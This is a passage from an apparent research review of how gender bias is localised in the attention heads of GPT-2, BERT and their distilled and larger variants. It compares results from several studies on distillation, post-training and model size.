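The top heads in the table seem to move every time the model changes, but further training may explain only part of this movement. Vig and colleagues found the strongest heads of the original GPT-2 small in layers 4 to 7, using the same dataset and the same kind of swap. The two studies disagree about an unmodified network, so they must have measured it differently.

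The effects of single dimensions were more stable, and in every version they were largest in the word embeddings and the first layer. This is weak evidence that the mechanism carried over, because swapping a word's embedding always amounts to swapping the word.

The lower total effects after fine-tuning, which Jeoung and Diesner interpret as a reduction in bias, may instead mean that the model lost much of its ability to predict pronouns. The fine-tuned model's total effect of 0.122 is about the same as the 0.12 that Vig and colleagues measured in an untrained GPT-2 small, which suggests that replacing "engineer" with "woman" in "The engineer said that" hardly changed its choice of pronoun. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different numbers of templates. The overall figures are also hard to interpret, because the original model's total of 2.865 is lower than the figures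 for both male-stereotyped occupations (3.964) and female-stereotyped ones (30.227), so it can't be an ordinary average.

The effect of debiasing depended on the test. Training on swapped text lowered GPT-2's CrowS-Pairs score from 56.87 to 54.96 but raised the association with gender on one SEAT test from about 0 to 0.86.

Yahia and colleagues studied post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, in three pairs of base and post-trained models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They used causal tracing on StereoSet items about gender, race and profession. In some runs, they took the restored state from the other model in the pair, to test whether a state from the base model would work in the post-trained one.

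They conclude that post-training largely preserves where the network carries the bias, but their evidence is about layers and word positions. They restored either the whole hidden state or the attention or feed-forward outputs of five to seven neighbouring layers, so the experiment would not show whether an effect had moved from one head to another within a layer.

### Smaller models trained to imitate larger ones

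In distillation, a small student model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger teacher model gives to every possible answer. For example, if "he" is masked in "The nurse said that he was tired", the teacher might give "she" a probability of 0.8 and "he" 0.15. Ordinary training would push the student towards "he", but distillation pushes it towards the teacher's probabilities, which favour "she", so the student can learn a stereotype even from a sentence that contradicts it.

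DistilBERT has six layers of 12 heads each, half as many layers as BERT base. It has 40% fewer parameters and keeps about 95% of BERT's performance. Hugging Face, the company that made DistilBERT and DistilGPT-2, published code that initializes a student with copies of the teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, so each of the student's heads begins as a copy of a particular head in the teacher.

The results of Vig and colleagues are weak evidence that some heads keep their roles after distillation. In one WinoBias example, the top three heads of DistilGPT-2 were heads 1 and 6 of layer 3 and head 6 of layer 2. If Hugging Face built the released model with this code, those heads started as copies of heads 1 and 6 of layer 7 and head 6 of layer 4 in GPT-2 small. Two of these three original heads are among the ten strongest in GPT-2 small. Head 6 of layer 4 and its copy in DistilGPT-2 also both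 attend to the person who goes against the stereotype.

Three heads drawn at random from all of DistilGPT-2 would produce at least two such matches about 1% of the time. Three drawn only from layers 2 and 3 would do so about 10% of the time. The match is suggestive, but much of it could come from both models having their strongest heads in the middle layers.

Leteno and colleagues ran the same tests on BERT and DistilBERT. The two models had similar accuracy and, in most occupations, similar gaps between women and men. In the occupations with the most lopsided gender ratios, DistilBERT's gap was equal to BERT's or smaller. Switching off different head numbers also changed DistilBERT's gaps by more similar amounts than it did BERT's. They recommend DistilBERT for data with rare occupations and lopsided gender ratios, provided that users check each occupation separately.

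The recommendation relies on the occupations where chance matters most. The smaller spread in DistilBERT also doesn't necessarily mean that its heads are more alike. Its predictions may be more stable when part of the model is missing, which would also reduce the spread. In the earlier calculation for paralegals, a 5% chance of a changed prediction gave an expected spread of 0.21, and a 3% chance would give 0.16.

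Earlier studies disagreed about how distillation affects bias in language models. Leteno and colleagues cite some in which it made bias worse and one in which it reduced bias. The latter study suggests that distillation works as regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely.

Results from Vig and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may arise because the answer depends on the test. On the unfiltered WinoBias sentences, the total effect was 0.115 in GPT-2 small and only 0.012 in DistilGPT-2. On the Professions sentences, DistilGPT-2 had the larger effect, 130.9 compared with 112.3. DistilBERT also had a larger effect than BERT base on Professions (16.3 compared with 3.7) and a smaller one on WinoBias under four of six scoring rules. The distilled models may have kept the simple link between an occupation and a pronoun while losing some of the ability to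 work out whom a pronoun refers to. If so, distillation would increase the bias measured by tests of that link and reduce the bias measured by tests of that ability.

*Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) tests smaller student models distilled from debiased teachers. The students did worse than their teachers, both on familiar kinds of data and on data from a different distribution. If a teacher kept some of its bias, the student could amplify it. The paper covers misleading correlations in general, so it does not show whether the same happens with gender.

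Similar general performance doesn't show that a finding carries over to a distilled model either. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* that a student can match its teacher's perplexity and still behave differently in rare situations, because the text used for distillation contains few examples of them. They tested truthfulness and ethical judgement in students distilled from a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 model. Their repairs improved the ethical judgement score by 5.3% to 8.6% and worsened perplexity by at most 1.56%. Perplexity could also stay nearly the same when distillation changes how a student treats women and men.

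### Larger models

Vig and colleagues repeated their experiments on GPT-2 models with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The table gives their total effects on the filtered sentences, the heads needed to match the effect of all heads on WinoBias, and the relative depth of the top three heads, where 0% is the first layer and 100% the last:

| Model | WinoBias | Winogender | Professions | Heads needed | Depth of top heads |
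|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.86 | 6%, about 4 | 40–60% |
| GPT-2 small | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.28 | 7%, about 10 | 36–45% |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.95 | 8%, about 31 | 26–43% |
| GPT-2 large | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.86 | 6%, about 43 | 43–46% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.22 | not reported | 34–36% |

The effect stayed concentrated in a similar share of the heads, though GPT-2 large has about ten times as many heads as the distilled model. The top heads also stayed near the middle of the network or somewhat before it. This pattern holds only within one kind of experiment. Chintam and colleagues used other sentences and another kind of swap, and found mostly late heads in GPT-2 small itself.

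On WinoBias, the total effect increased almost ninefold from the smallest model to the largest. Part of the increase comes from the ratio Vig and colleagues used as a score. On two of their other measures, the effect rose from 0.045 to 0.205 and from 0.358 to 0.456. The larger models also followed the stereotype more consistently. Judging by how many sentences were left after filtering, changing the pronoun pushed DistilGPT-2 against the stereotype in about 79 of 160 sentences, which is close to chance, and GPT-2 XL in only about 25.

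This does not necessarily mean larger models have stronger stereotypes. To show a stereotype on WinoBias, a model has to connect "she" with one of the two people and then choose an ending that suits that person. A small model that can't do this will look unbiased. The Professions sentences need only a link between one word and a pronoun. On these, the effect showed no steady trend across the first four models but was about twice as large in GPT-2 XL.

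In masked models, how the effect changes with model size depends on the test. On WinoBias, BERT large had a larger effect than BERT base under all six scoring rules. On Professions, the effect fell from base to large, from 3.7 to 1.8 in BERT and from 29.6 to 1.8 in RoBERTa.

Other studies disagree about whether larger models use more heads for the same task. Tigges and colleagues found that circuits, which in their study consist of heads and feed-forward networks, tended to have more components in larger models. For gendered pronouns, the correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6. If that correlation covers six models, one at least as strong would arise by chance about one time in five. In the Qwen2.5 family, He and colleagues found that the number of heads did not grow steadily with model size. For recalling a country's capital, the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters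 each needed three heads, and the one with 1.5 billion needed two.

Methods for reducing bias carry over more easily than lists of heads, because they repeat the search for each model. FASP lowered bias, by its own measure, in all six models tested, and ROBIN narrowed the pronoun gap it measured in the distilled models as well as in BERT and GPT-2. But Alam could not reproduce the benefit of DiffHeads in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

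GPT-2 XL is small by current standards, and most later work on individual gender heads uses models with at most about 9 billion parameters. Yahia and colleagues tracked bias scores through the training of OLMo 2 models with up to 13 billion parameters. The scores rose early in pretraining and then changed little, but they used causal tracing only on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Limisiewicz and colleagues traced gender through LLaMA models with up to 65 billion parameters and found similar patterns at corresponding depths. They restored the outputs of whole layers or sublayers, so their results don't establish whether a similarly small share of heads carries the effect at that size.
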